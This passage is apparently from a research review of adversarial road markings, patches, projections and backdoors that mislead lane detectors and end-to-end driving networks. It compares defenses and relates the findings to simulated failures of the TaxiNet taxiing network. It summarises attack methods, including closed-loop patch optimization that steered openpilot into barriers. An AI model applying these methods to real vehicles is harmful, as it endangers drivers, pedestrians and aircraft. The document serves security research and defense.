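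Radar and ultrasonic sensors can in principle show that a projected pedestrian is fake, because a real one has depth, but they do not detect painted lines and so cannot help distinguish a projected line from a real one.

### Bending a line that is really there

The *dirty road patch* of Sato and colleagues is a printed covering that looks like an ordinary road repair with some dirt on it. The real lane lines stay visible on the patch, and every other mark is darker than the paint, so a driver still sees the correct lane. The detector also finds the lines but gets their shape wrong.

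A pattern that fools the detector in separate images usually fails to steer the car off course. One bad frame barely moves the car, and once the car begins to turn, its camera captures the patch from a position that the original images did not include.

Errors that persist in the same direction have a much larger effect, because each one adds to the steering angle. While the steering keeps turning at its limit, the sideways distance y grows with the cube of time t:

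y = jt³/6

Here j is the rate at which the sideways acceleration increases. The maximum shift of 0.3 mm in one 0.05-second frame at 45 mph implies an acceleration of 0.24 m/s² at the end of that frame, and so a j of about 4.8 m/s³. At that rate, the car passes the 0.285 m limit for a local road after about 0.7 seconds and is 0.8 m off its path after one second, or 20 frames. These figures are calculated from the paper's numbers and are not among its test results.

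To keep the errors consistent, the method has to predict what the camera will see after the car starts to swerve. It begins with a recording of the road without a patch. For each frame, it calculates where the car would be after the earlier steering commands, then shifts and rotates the recorded view to match. It adds the patch to this new view, the detector processes it, and the resulting steering command determines the next view, forming a closed loop.

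A second obstacle was openpilot's steering controller. A white-box attacker can normally calculate how each pixel affects the output, but the controller prevents this. Sato and colleagues instead measured how sharply a pattern bent the planned path between the two detected lines, then adjusted the pattern to bend the path further.

The least visible patches succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, after 0.903 seconds on average. Two versions that were more visible succeeded in all 80, after just under 0.89 seconds. For comparison, the researchers also optimized patches for single frames, allowing for small changes in position and angle. On 12 m of road, these single-frame patches never succeeded, while the full method succeeded in 66% of scenarios. On 36 m, the single-frame patches succeeded in 50% and the full method in 100%.

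A driver has little chance of preventing the departure. Even the shortest reaction time Jing and colleagues cited, 1.20 seconds, is longer than the 0.9 seconds the patches took to cause it. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would take over if they saw even the most visible patch 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded.

These patches were large, however, at 5.4 m wide and up to 36 m long, covering up to about 194 m² of road. In a driving simulator test of openpilot, the patch was 70 m long. The researchers ran the test ten times from each of 18 starting positions in two settings, and every run ended in a collision with a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck.

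### The Camry test and emergency braking

The simulator did not include automatic emergency braking, so Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and left the car's own emergency braking on. They replaced the lane detector's output with errors recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road, and drove at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside the lane.

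The car hit the boxes in all ten attack runs and in none of the ten normal runs. The collision warning sounded in five of the attack runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brakes never activated. The lane departure warning was useless because it relied on the same corrupted lane detector. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota's system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so a metal barrier might have triggered the brakes.

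The Camry drives therefore confirm that such errors can steer a real car into an obstacle. The researchers tested separately, on a road at one-twelfth scale, whether a printed patch can cause the errors. openpilot's camera viewed a printed patch from a fixed position, and the software commanded a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the predicted 23.4°. Without the patch, it commanded 0.9° to the right. The command stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to a cloudy midday.

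Nobody in this study drove a full-size car over a full-size patch. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) takes the same shortcut of altering the network's output, but cautions that only some patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving. Results from injected errors leave out the patches that would have failed to cause a wrong prediction.

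### Turns that vanish from the map

Some self-driving systems use several cameras to map road edges and lane dividers as they drive. Lou and colleagues found that the models that do this tend to map the two sides of a road as mirror images. Even with no interference, a model called MapTR mapped 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks and merges, as symmetric. Another, VectorMapNet, did so in 60 of 100.

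A flashlight or printed patch at the roadside can exploit this tendency by obscuring the place where one edge turns away. The model then copies the straight edge opposite, so the turn is missing from the map. The flashlight attacks needed only black-box access to the model, while the patches required full knowledge of it. On recorded drives, the attacks made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable. In a variant that made the road appear to turn too early, as many as 27% of the planned paths ran into the real road edge.

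The researchers also drove a test vehicle through five asymmetric scenes and produced false maps in all of them. In one comparison, a flashlight at a random position distorted the map slightly, while one at the calculated position removed the turn from it. The vehicle tests measured map errors, and the figures for unsafe paths come from the recorded drives.

Here the network fails by filling in a hidden part of the scene with the layout it learned as typical. An aircraft network trained mostly on straight centerlines might make a similar error where the line curves or branches. This is an inference from results on road systems, as Lou and colleagues did not test an aircraft system.

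### Networks that steer without finding lines

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) showed that marks on the road can mislead an end-to-end driving network, even though it produces no detected lane line for an attacker to add or bend. They painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator and tested two networks, concentrating on the one that had learned by imitating human drivers. They chose each new pattern based on how the car had driven with earlier ones, so they did not need access to the network's internals.

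Two black lines caused more serious violations than one, and right turns were the easiest to disrupt. The results also depended heavily on which quantity the search was set to increase. The table gives the share of 600 runs in which the car committed no violation.

| What the search tried to increase | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total steering in one direction | 18.2% | 99% | 72.2% |
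| Distance from the normal path | 64.6% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Total change in steering from a normal run | 0.2% | 22.7% | 0% |

The other two measures uncovered many violations on the straight road, where the first row alone makes the network look almost immune. The first measure missed them because the car could swerve one way and then recover, so its steering angles largely canceled out and the search could not distinguish good attacks from bad ones. A test may therefore find no dangerous marks because it searched badly, and the same is true of tests of aircraft systems.

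Each search concentrated on patterns that had already worked, so the percentages are higher than the chance that an arbitrary black line causes a violation.

Directing the car was much harder than making it fail. Boloor and colleagues also tried to make it take a different route through an intersection without a collision or violation. They succeeded in 25.9% of attempts to make a car go straight when it should have turned right, but in only 1.4% of attempts to make it turn left when it should have turned right. They never made a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

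The researchers then examined which parts of the images the network was responding to. It seemed to respond to the black lines partly as if they were a curb or barrier like those in left turns, so it steered sharply left when it should have turned right. The marks did not have to resemble lane paint, because they made the network respond as if it were in a different scene. This system is the closest in structure to TaxiNet with its controller of all the road systems in these studies. But the researchers ran the experiment entirely in a simulator, with networks from before 2020.

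Newer work has tested such attacks outside the simulator. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that steers an end-to-end driving network with a changing patch, shown on a phone screen in a test on a physical platform. In one setting, the steering angle averaged +1.4° in normal driving, −20.5° with the left-turn patch (peaking at −50°), and +13.1° with the right-turn patch. A patch meant to keep the vehicle straight brought the angle back close to zero. In a second setting, the right-turn patch held the average at +10.0°. This is finer control than Boloor and colleagues achieved with fixed black lines, but steering angles on a test platform don't show that a car would leave its lane in traffic.

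A patch can also make an end-to-end system dangerous without affecting how well it stays on the road. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark to test planners that generate possible paths and score them. A single patch design for all scenes raised the share of cases in which the DiffusionDrive planner came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a detailed test on one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and no planner left the road or entered the wrong lane under any condition. One drive is a small sample, but the result suggests that a successful patch attack isn't necessarily evidence about lane keeping.

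### Trained-in triggers and ordinary shadows

An attacker who can tamper with a detector's training data may not need a special mark on the road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a detector with a hidden flaw that traffic cones trigger. The researchers photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the flaw corrupted the detected lanes in 57% of 100 images. Artificial rain, blur and occlusion lowered this to between 45% and 49%. The test covered only the detector's output. The attack also requires someone to plant altered images before training, which is access that none of the other attackers needed.

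Lane detectors can also make errors without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 14 kinds of misleading but natural conditions, including shadows, reflections and tire marks. On average, the accuracy of conventional lane detectors fell by 5.27%, and their F1 score, which counts both missed and false lanes, fell by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20%.

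These averages are modest compared with the success rates of the deliberate attacks, as expected when nobody has chosen the worst position or shape. But a small average loss can include a few long-lasting errors, which are the ones that move a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tested openpilot and LMDrive, a driving network that follows instructions in ordinary language, in closed-loop simulation. Natural illusions led both to wrong decisions that ended in accidents.

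## Comparisons of lane detectors and of defenses

The attacks on Tesla and openpilot matter more for taxiway tracking if different networks that follow painted lines share the same weaknesses. Lane detectors often share them, at least when trained on the same images. However, TaxiNet is not a lane detector, and there is less evidence on networks more like it, with more mixed results.

### Four families of lane detector

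Sato and Chen, in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2022, divide lane detectors into four families and test one network from each.

- Segmentation networks decide for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane line. Tesla's 2018 detector worked this way, and the test used a network called SCNN.
- Row-wise networks pick the most likely position of each line in every row of the image, which takes less computation. The test used UltraFast.
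- Curve-fitting networks directly output the coefficients of a smooth curve. openpilot's older detector was of this type, and the test used PolyLaneNet.
- Anchor-based networks start from preset straight lines and estimate how far the real line lies to the side of them. The test used LaneATT.

Because these outputs differ, the researchers needed a single attack goal that would suit all four. They chose the "expected road center", the average position of all detected lines, weighted by their probabilities. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, give this formula for segmentation and row-wise networks:

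C = (1 / LH) Σ i · P(l, i, j)

P(l, i, j) is the probability that line l passes through column i of row j. L is the number of lines the network can output, H is the number of rows, and the sum covers every line, column and row. If positions run from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right, two lines at 0.3 and 0.7 give a center of 0.5. If an attack makes the left line appear at 0.5, the center moves to 0.6. The attacker raises C to send the car right and lowers it to send the car left.

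Sato and Chen compared three attacks. The first was the dirty road patch, designed with full knowledge of the network. The second was a black-box version, which uses the network's responses to many trial images to estimate how to improve the patch. The third was a drawn line, and a black-box search selected its end points and width.

They simulated the car's path on 20 highway recordings, with one attack to the left and one to the right on each, giving 40 scenarios per network. openpilot's controller steered toward the middle of the two detected lines. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, the same highway criterion as before. The "no attack" column shows how often the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path without any attack.

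| Network | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

Every network was vulnerable to every attack, but to very different degrees. The drawn line, the simplest of the three attacks, worked better than the white-box patch on two of the networks. LaneATT may be especially vulnerable because a straight drawn line closely resembles its preset lines. Sato and Chen could not test this explanation because LaneATT was the only anchor-based network with public code.

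PolyLaneNet did best throughout. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, the 2021 preprint of the same study, explains that this is partly because the model is biased toward straight lines and highways are mostly straight. It might lose that advantage on curved lines, such as a taxiway centerline at a turn.

Sato and Chen also suggest that Tesla and comma.ai chose the more resistant families by careful design. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only one network per family, so the results could reflect the particular network rather than the family. SCNN is also not Tesla's detector, and PolyLaneNet is not openpilot's. Sato and colleagues' 36 m white line defeated openpilot's own detector in 54% of scenarios, compared with 30% for PolyLaneNet in Sato and Chen's tests, though Sato and colleagues used a looser criterion on local roads.

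### Marks made for one detector often fool another

The researchers then tested each attack on the three networks it had not been designed for, this time counting a deviation to either side as a success. White-box patches succeeded in 83% of these cases on average, compared with 91% on the networks they were designed for. For drawn lines, the averages were 74% and 77%. (These averages are calculated from the published results for each pair of networks.)

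Lines designed to fool PolyLaneNet succeeded 48% of the time, but lines designed to fool LaneATT also fooled PolyLaneNet 90% of the time. PolyLaneNet had looked resistant mainly because the search had failed to find the lines that would defeat it. Boloor and colleagues had the same problem when one of their search goals made a straight road look almost safe.

However, counting deviations to either side makes success easier, and three of the four networks were already unsteady without an attack. Sato and Chen report no comparison with randomly placed lines, which would show how much of the success came from the design of the marks. The published paper also says the black-box patch moved UltraFast in the intended direction in 50% of scenarios but in either direction in only 48%. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, and the preprint's chart gives it as 93%.

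All four networks learned the same task from the same public collection of highway images, released for the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Training on the same task and images makes shared weaknesses more likely. TaxiNet learned a different task from images of an airport, so the high transfer rates among lane detectors do not apply to it directly.

### A good accuracy score does not mean a safe path

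Developers usually rank lane detectors by accuracy on stored images, which is the share of sampled points where the detected line lies within 20 pixels of the true one. This score leaves out much of what matters for steering. A detected line can be more than 20 pixels off and still keep the car straight if it runs parallel to the real one. Errors close to the car affect steering more than distant ones, but the score weights them equally. It also includes the lines of neighboring lanes, which the car does not need for centering.

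To compare detection accuracy with driving performance, Sato and Chen labeled the lane lines in 100 one-second highway clips, 2,000 frames in all. They then simulated the car's path through each clip and recorded its largest distance from the lane center. They used the white-box dirty road patch attack.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Largest deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Largest deviation, attack |
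|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet was 15 percentage points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car just as close to the center. Under attack, it had the second-lowest accuracy and the smallest deviation.

The researchers also measured the correlation between accuracy and deviation across the clips for each network. In normal driving it ranged from −0.57 to −0.65. Deviation is an error, so a useful accuracy score should fall as deviation rises, as it did here. The researchers misread the negative values as a sign that higher accuracy may have made driving worse.

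Under attack, this relationship almost disappeared. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to +0.08, so accuracy accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in deviation. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary driving but a very poor predictor of how far an attack will push the car.

Additional training also changed the ranking. Sato and Chen trained all four networks further on 100 other clips from the same collection of drives. This raised PolyLaneNet's accuracy without an attack from 78% to 93% and cut its deviation from 0.20 m to 0.13 m, but it also made the network easier to attack. Its deviation under attack grew from 0.38 m to 0.54 m, slightly more than SCNN's 0.52 m, which contradicts the paper's claim that PolyLaneNet was still the most robust. Resistance to attack thus depended on the training as well as on the family.

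The researchers propose a score that takes less computation than full simulation and needs only one image. The simulated car steers once according to the detected lines and then follows the true lane center for a few more frames, while the software records how far it strays. Under attack, this score's correlation with the deviation in full simulation was between 0.93 and 0.97.

Lane accuracy is a poor guide to how a misleading mark affects a car. TaxiNet's average error on stored images is the same kind of measure and might be just as poor a guide for aircraft, though this is an inference from cars.

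The same caution applies to *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of natural illusions built in the CARLA simulator. It contains 94 editable scenes and 90,292 images, with 14 types of illusion at five levels of severity. Some illusions, such as repairs that form lines along the road and strips of sunlight between the shadows of rails or wires, are close to the deliberate attacks. Detectors from five families (the four above and one that finds key points and groups them into lines) lost 5.37% of their accuracy on average and 7.39% under shadows, nearly the same as in the 2026 study of natural illusions.

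In simulated drives, the illusions also caused cars running openpilot and Apollo to crash. As a defense, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on especially difficult examples, which improved performance by 3.76% under the lighting illusions.

### Networks that output a number

TaxiNet, which outputs two error estimates, belongs to none of these families. The closest road equivalents are networks that turn an image into a steering angle. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) describes the first attack on such networks that its authors knew of. They also tested a network that only chose between left, straight and right.

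In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) attacked three steering networks trained on real road images. The networks output the steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, with a typical error of about 0.1. An attack counted as successful if it changed the output by more than 0.3.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, four of the five attack methods succeeded on 98% of images on average. The fifth, which makes only a few simple adjustments to each pixel, averaged 36%. The researchers then reused altered images or patterns made for one network on the other two, and average success fell to about 4%. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

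For these figures, Deng and colleagues assumed that malicious software inside the car could change the whole camera image before it reached the network. Marks on the ground give an attacker much less control, so the 98% probably overstates what such marks could achieve. The study also tested single images without simulating where the car would go.

The 4% can be reconciled with Keen Lab's success on a Tesla network whose internals it did not know, because the two teams had different access. Keen Lab could test its marks on the car's own software, and Jing and colleagues found their best one in 87 trials. Deng and colleagues allowed no trials on the target network, so each attack had to work on the first attempt. Both tests are called "black-box", but only the test by Deng and colleagues measures how well an attack transfers to an unfamiliar network.

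Keen Lab only had to make a line appear in the detector's output, whereas an attack on a steering network has to shift a number by a set amount, with no intermediate line to create. The same is true of an attack on TaxiNet.

Deng and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the details of their networks secret. Secrecy would help against attackers who can only guess at the design, but in the Tesla case it did not stop a team that had the same model of car and could test its software.

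Attacks transferred much better between lane detectors than between steering networks, and the reason for this is also unclear. Deng and colleagues suggest that networks that output numbers may learn more varied solutions to the same task, but they did not test this. The type of mark may also matter, because fine pixel changes can exploit quirks of one network, whereas any network that follows lines has to respond to something that looks like a line. In Deng and colleagues' results, the method that distorted images most also transferred best.

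Some of the pixel patterns resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the original picture, even though these networks have no separate lane-detection step. A network can depend on painted lines without outputting a line, so the low transfer rate for pixel changes is weak evidence that TaxiNet would ignore a false line on the pavement.

The same study tried four defenses. Training on altered images barely helped against the four strong methods, which still succeeded at least about 90% of the time. A monitor for unusual computer activity could detect some attacks that ran on the car's own processor, but it would not detect a mark on the ground. The most promising defense compared the network's output for the original image with its output for a simplified copy and raised an alarm if they differed too much. At its best setting, it caught 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of normal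 images, or one per second on average for a camera that takes 20 images a second.

### A second network to check the lines

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) adds a small network to check each detected line, rather than making the lane detector itself more robust. The software cuts out a strip of the image along the detected line and straightens it to remove the effects of perspective and curvature. The network, which has three layers, then classifies the strip as real or fake. Xu, Ju and Wagner trained the network on real lane lines and on false curves that start on a real line and drift away from it.

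The check takes about 3 milliseconds per image and slowed the system from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. It works with any detector that outputs lines, without retraining it.

The researchers tested the defense on one segmentation network, LaneNet, with two kinds of attack. The first made slight changes to pixels anywhere in the image. The second changed pixels by any amount within a square patch, which in one version represented a patch about 3 feet wide on the road. They also tested adaptive attacks, designed to fool the checking network as well as the detector.

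| Attack | False lines caught | False lines caught, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to the whole image | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Patch of fixed size in the image | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Patch scaled as if on the road | 98.3% | 97.7% |

In these tests, the check wrongly rejected about 4 to 5% of real lines, which is a lot for a car that processes many images a second. When the check is limited to rejecting at most 1% of real lines, it misses 49.6% of the false lines from the adaptive whole-image attack.

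The adaptive attacks may also have been weaker than possible because they fooled the detector first and the checking network second, and the second step could undo part of the first. Xu and colleagues tried repeating the two steps, but this made the attack less effective, and they left a better combined attack for future work.

The main limitation is that most of the false lines in these tests were reported where the road had no paint. A sticker, a drawn line or a strip of sunlight puts something bright exactly where the detector reports a line, so the straightened strip would look much more like a real marking. The study did not test this case. It also included no driving, so the effect on a car's path is unknown.

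The basic TaxiNet could not use this defense because it does not output a line for the defense to cut out and check. A taxiing system would first need a network that locates the centerline in the image.

### Steering that allows for uncertainty

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, accepted that the lane detector would sometimes be wrong and changed how openpilot responds. They noticed that the detector's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch. Openpilot originally responded by relying more on a separately predicted path, but the patch bent that path too.

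In their version, a drop in confidence activates a second network. It processes the same image 20 times, each time with a random fifth of certain connections switched off. If the results vary widely, the network is uncertain. The software adds this variation to a second estimate, for noise in the image itself:

σ²_total = σ²_model + σ²_data

It uses the total to mark out a cautious area between the lines and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. It can also reuse the most confident result from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds) while the car brakes.

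On a recorded highway drive at 20 m/s, the patch pushed the original openpilot more than 1.5 m off course, and the new version reduced this deviation by 66.8%. In a driving simulator, with patches at several distances and different amounts of altered surface, the new version cut the deviation from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91% and enough to keep the car in its lane. It still processed about 20 frames a second, openpilot's normal rate.

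The defense by Jiao and colleagues requires extra computation and may brake unnecessarily. They report that the car stayed centered in normal driving, but not how often worn paint or shadows would make it brake. They tested the defense only against dirty road patches, none of which were adapted to keep the network's confidence high.

A fake-lane attack might never trigger this defense, which activates only when the detector's confidence drops. Tesla's software detected Keen Lab's false line with high confidence, so a system with this defense would keep steering as usual. The defense is better suited to marks that lower the detector's confidence.

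Unlike the line check, this method does not need a detected line, so it could also work with a network that estimates cross-track error and heading error. The network could process each image several times and measure how much the two estimates vary, and the aircraft could slow down or stop when they vary too much. This is an inference from the road system, which Jiao and colleagues tested only on recorded drives and in simulation.

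## Simulated taxiing: markings, shadows and crossings that misled TaxiNet

In simulator tests, a crossing runway, the aircraft's own shadow and a painted side stripe have all caused aircraft guided by TaxiNet to steer wrongly, in some cases off the runway. Although nobody arranged these features to cause a failure, the tests are the closest parallel in aviation to the attacks on cars, because in each case the network misinterpreted what was on the ground and the aircraft followed its estimates.

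### No published test with deliberate marks

Several searches of research papers and the web found no study, in a simulator or at an airport, that tested whether marks deliberately placed on the ground could mislead a taxiing network. Collins Aerospace did simulate a defect in the learned component of Boeing's taxiing system, to demonstrate software that monitors the system and intervenes to keep the aircraft safe, but that test did not involve a mark in the camera's view.

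In a footnote, Fremont and colleagues describe the nearest thing to a planted mark, a tire mark on the simulated runway whose position and appearance their software could vary. It had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, so they removed it to keep the study simple.

The footnote describes the only known case in which researchers added a mark to the pavement in front of Boeing's network, and the mark made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that any unexpected mark will pull an aircraft off its line. It is weaker evidence about fake-lane attacks, because tire marks are dark, while Keen Lab's stickers and the projected lines were bright, like paint.

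Fremont and colleagues also give no figures for the tire mark and do not say how thoroughly they searched for its worst position. The search can affect the result a great deal. Boloor and colleagues found that one of their search methods made a vulnerable driving network look almost immune to black lines.

### Over 4,000 runs on one runway

Boeing gave Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be. After a first round of experiments, they learned how Boeing had trained it, then trained their own copy and repeated the tests. The results were similar, and the published figures come from this second round.

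A program chose the conditions for each run at random. The time of day was between 6 am and 6 pm, the sky had one of six cloud types, and it rained in a third of the runs. The aircraft started up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 8 m to either side of the centerline, with its heading up to 30° off the centerline's direction. From any of these positions it could reach the centerline within 10 seconds. X-Plane then simulated the whole system in a closed loop.

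In over 4,000 runs, Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time. In 9.1% of runs, the aircraft left the runway entirely.

To find out why, the researchers gave each run a score that measures how far it was from breaking the requirement. For the relaxed requirement, the standard definition of this score reduces to

ρ = 1.5 − max |p|,

where p is the cross-track error in meters and the maximum covers everything after the first 10 seconds. An aircraft that strays no more than 1.1 m in that time scores 0.4 and passes. One that strays 5 m scores −3.5 and fails.

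TaxiNet passed almost all runs in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attribute to dim light. At 8 am, it did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), a later study of Boeing's system, accounts for such differences by dividing Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set and analyzing taxiing separately for each.

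Performance was similar along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 m the aircraft veered completely off it. The lowest median score there was −32, which corresponds to more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, where both the centerline and the edge markings are obscured in the simulated images.

This failure is more like the effect of a lane-removal attack than a fake-lane attack, because the network lost the markings it needed. The Tesla also crossed a gap in the paint, but Keen Lab needed stickers to misdirect it, whereas the aircraft went off course without any added marks.

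The researchers did not restore the missing markings to test whether their absence caused this failure. The pavement or paint of the other runway might also have led the network toward it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured markings, along with a controller malfunction, among the events that could send a self-taxiing aircraft off the side of a runway.

### The aircraft's own shadow

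The poor results at 2–3 pm under a clear sky were harder to explain. The runway was bright and easy to see, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, so brightness was not the problem. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under clouds.

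To test this explanation, they kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed and varied only the time of day, first with normal rendering and then with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon in the normal runs, but the fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

The two sets of runs differed only in whether X-Plane drew shadows, which is good evidence that the shadow caused the irregular afternoon results. An aircraft's shadow moves with it, so it can affect consecutive images and cause a lasting error rather than a single bad estimate.

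### Retraining helped, but not enough at the crossing

The researchers next trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original. For the first, they drew the images at random from the conditions used in the tests. For the second, they spread the conditions more evenly. For the third, they took half the images from 1,200 to 1,600 m along the runway, around the crossing, and 35% from the first 400 m, where the network also had difficulty.

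| Version of TaxiNet | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, although the researchers had not designed a defense against shadows. The original training images probably covered too few lighting conditions.

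The failure at the crossing was harder to fix, and the second version still failed there. The third rarely left the runway, but it typically strayed several meters from the line at the crossing and did worse than the other two new versions along the rest of the runway.

Extra training on a known problem could make the whole system worse. Fremont and colleagues further trained the first new version, which had passed 82% of runs, with 20% more images. The pass rate rose to 85% when the extra images showed ordinary conditions, but fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing. A developer who finds that a mark misleads a network therefore cannot assume that adding pictures of the mark will fix the problem without creating others.

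Even the best version of TaxiNet failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues call this clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### A side stripe taken for the centerline

Chakraborty and Bansal reported the failure most like a fake-lane attack. They studied the Stanford version of TaxiNet on its usual simulated runway at Grant County. They mapped the starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway, rather than testing random runs.

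Their method, reachability analysis, describes the aircraft by its cross-track error, distance along the runway and heading error. The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the possible values into a grid with 101 steps in each direction, which gives about a million combinations. The grid covers 11 m to either side of the centerline, 100 to 250 m along the runway and headings up to 28° to either side.
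2. Have the simulator draw what the camera would see at each grid point, and record the steering command that results from the network's estimates.
3. Mark every position at least 10 m from the centerline as a failure, because the aircraft is then off the runway.
4. Work backward from these failures. If the steering command at some point leads to a failure, or to a point already marked as unsafe, mark that point as unsafe too.

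The unsafe points form the failure set. Chakraborty and Bansal computed it and picked out the failures in about 6.5 hours, because the network processes each image only once. They estimated that simulating a separate run from every point would take about 67 days.

They also computed the failure set for an imaginary network that always gives the correct position. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts too close to the edge and points outward cannot turn back in time. Any unsafe points outside this set are due to the real network's errors. Many of these were near the edges, where the camera saw little of the runway. More were to the right of the centerline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

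About 110 m along the runway, the failure set was unexpectedly large on the right. The researchers simulated a run from one of these points and saw from the images that the network had mistaken a side-stripe marking for the centerline. The aircraft steered toward the marking and left the runway.

Three further tests support this explanation:

- **Masking.** The researchers covered the marking in the images with a patch the color of the runway. From the same starting point, the aircraft now stayed on the runway and completed its run.
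- **Night.** At 9 pm, when the marking was too dark for the network to detect, the aircraft also succeeded from this point.
- **Blending.** The researchers took the night image from this point and replaced only the marking with different mixtures of its morning and night appearance. The dimmer the marking, the smaller the error in the estimated cross-track position.

The blending test is useful because its images differed only in the marking, whereas morning and night images differ in many ways. It measured the network's estimate for one position, not the aircraft's path, but the masking test showed the effect on the path.

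Darkness did not make the aircraft safer everywhere. At 190 m along the runway, near the left edge, the network could not detect the centerline properly at night, and the aircraft left the runway. In the morning, the aircraft completed the run from the same position.

Random testing could easily have missed the side-stripe failure. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to produce it once. At that rate, 4,000 random runs would include only about 28 examples, which someone would have to recognize among the other failures.

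### How close is this to the Tesla result?

Although the circumstances were quite different, the side stripe, like Keen Lab's stickers, made the system accept the wrong line and steer toward it in a closed loop.

| | Tesla stickers | Side stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Real car on a road | Simulated aircraft on a runway |
| False line | Small stickers placed on purpose | Full-sized runway marking |
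| Correct line | Missing across the intersection | Apparently readable once the marking was masked |
| Starting position | Normal driving in its lane | Particular positions to the right of the centerline |
| Outcome | Entered the oncoming lane | Left the runway |
| Frequency | Not reported | About once in 145 random simulations |

The most important difference in the aircraft's favor is that it started well off its line, while the car approached the intersection normally. In the undisturbed tests by Julian and colleagues, a similar system reliably brought the aircraft close to the line. An aircraft that is already tracking well might therefore never reach a position from which the side stripe misleads it, unless something else, such as a shadow or a crossing, pushes it off the line first. This is an inference, as the studies did not test such a sequence.

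A full-sized runway marking is also much more conspicuous than the 1 cm strips that Jing and colleagues used against the Tesla, so the aircraft result does not show that a small or faint mark would have the same effect.

In another respect, the aircraft failure is the more worrying of the two. Keen Lab's stickers worked where the real line was missing, but the masking test suggests that the aircraft's camera captured enough of the runway for the network to find the right path. The network still followed the wrong marking when that marking was visible.

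Chakraborty and Bansal also kept the markings fixed and searched for dangerous positions, whereas an attacker would choose the marks. The figure of one failure in 145 simulations therefore does not estimate how often a deliberate attack would succeed. That rate could be higher or lower, depending on how well the attacker's marks resembled a centerline from the positions a taxiing aircraft normally occupies.

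### A blue line and Boeing's network

The side-stripe failure occurred in a small research network, and there is weaker evidence of the same problem in Boeing's own, larger network. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues examined 13,885 images and the larger network's estimates for them. They looked for groups of artificial neurons whose on-or-off states correlated with correct or incorrect estimates, then highlighted the pixels that most influenced those neurons.

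When the network estimated the cross-track error to within 1 m, the highlighted area usually lay between the aircraft's nose and the centerline, where a person would also look. In one series of images with larger errors, the highlighted pixels suggested that a blue line had interfered with the estimate. In another, no part of the image stood out, so the network may not have found any useful feature.

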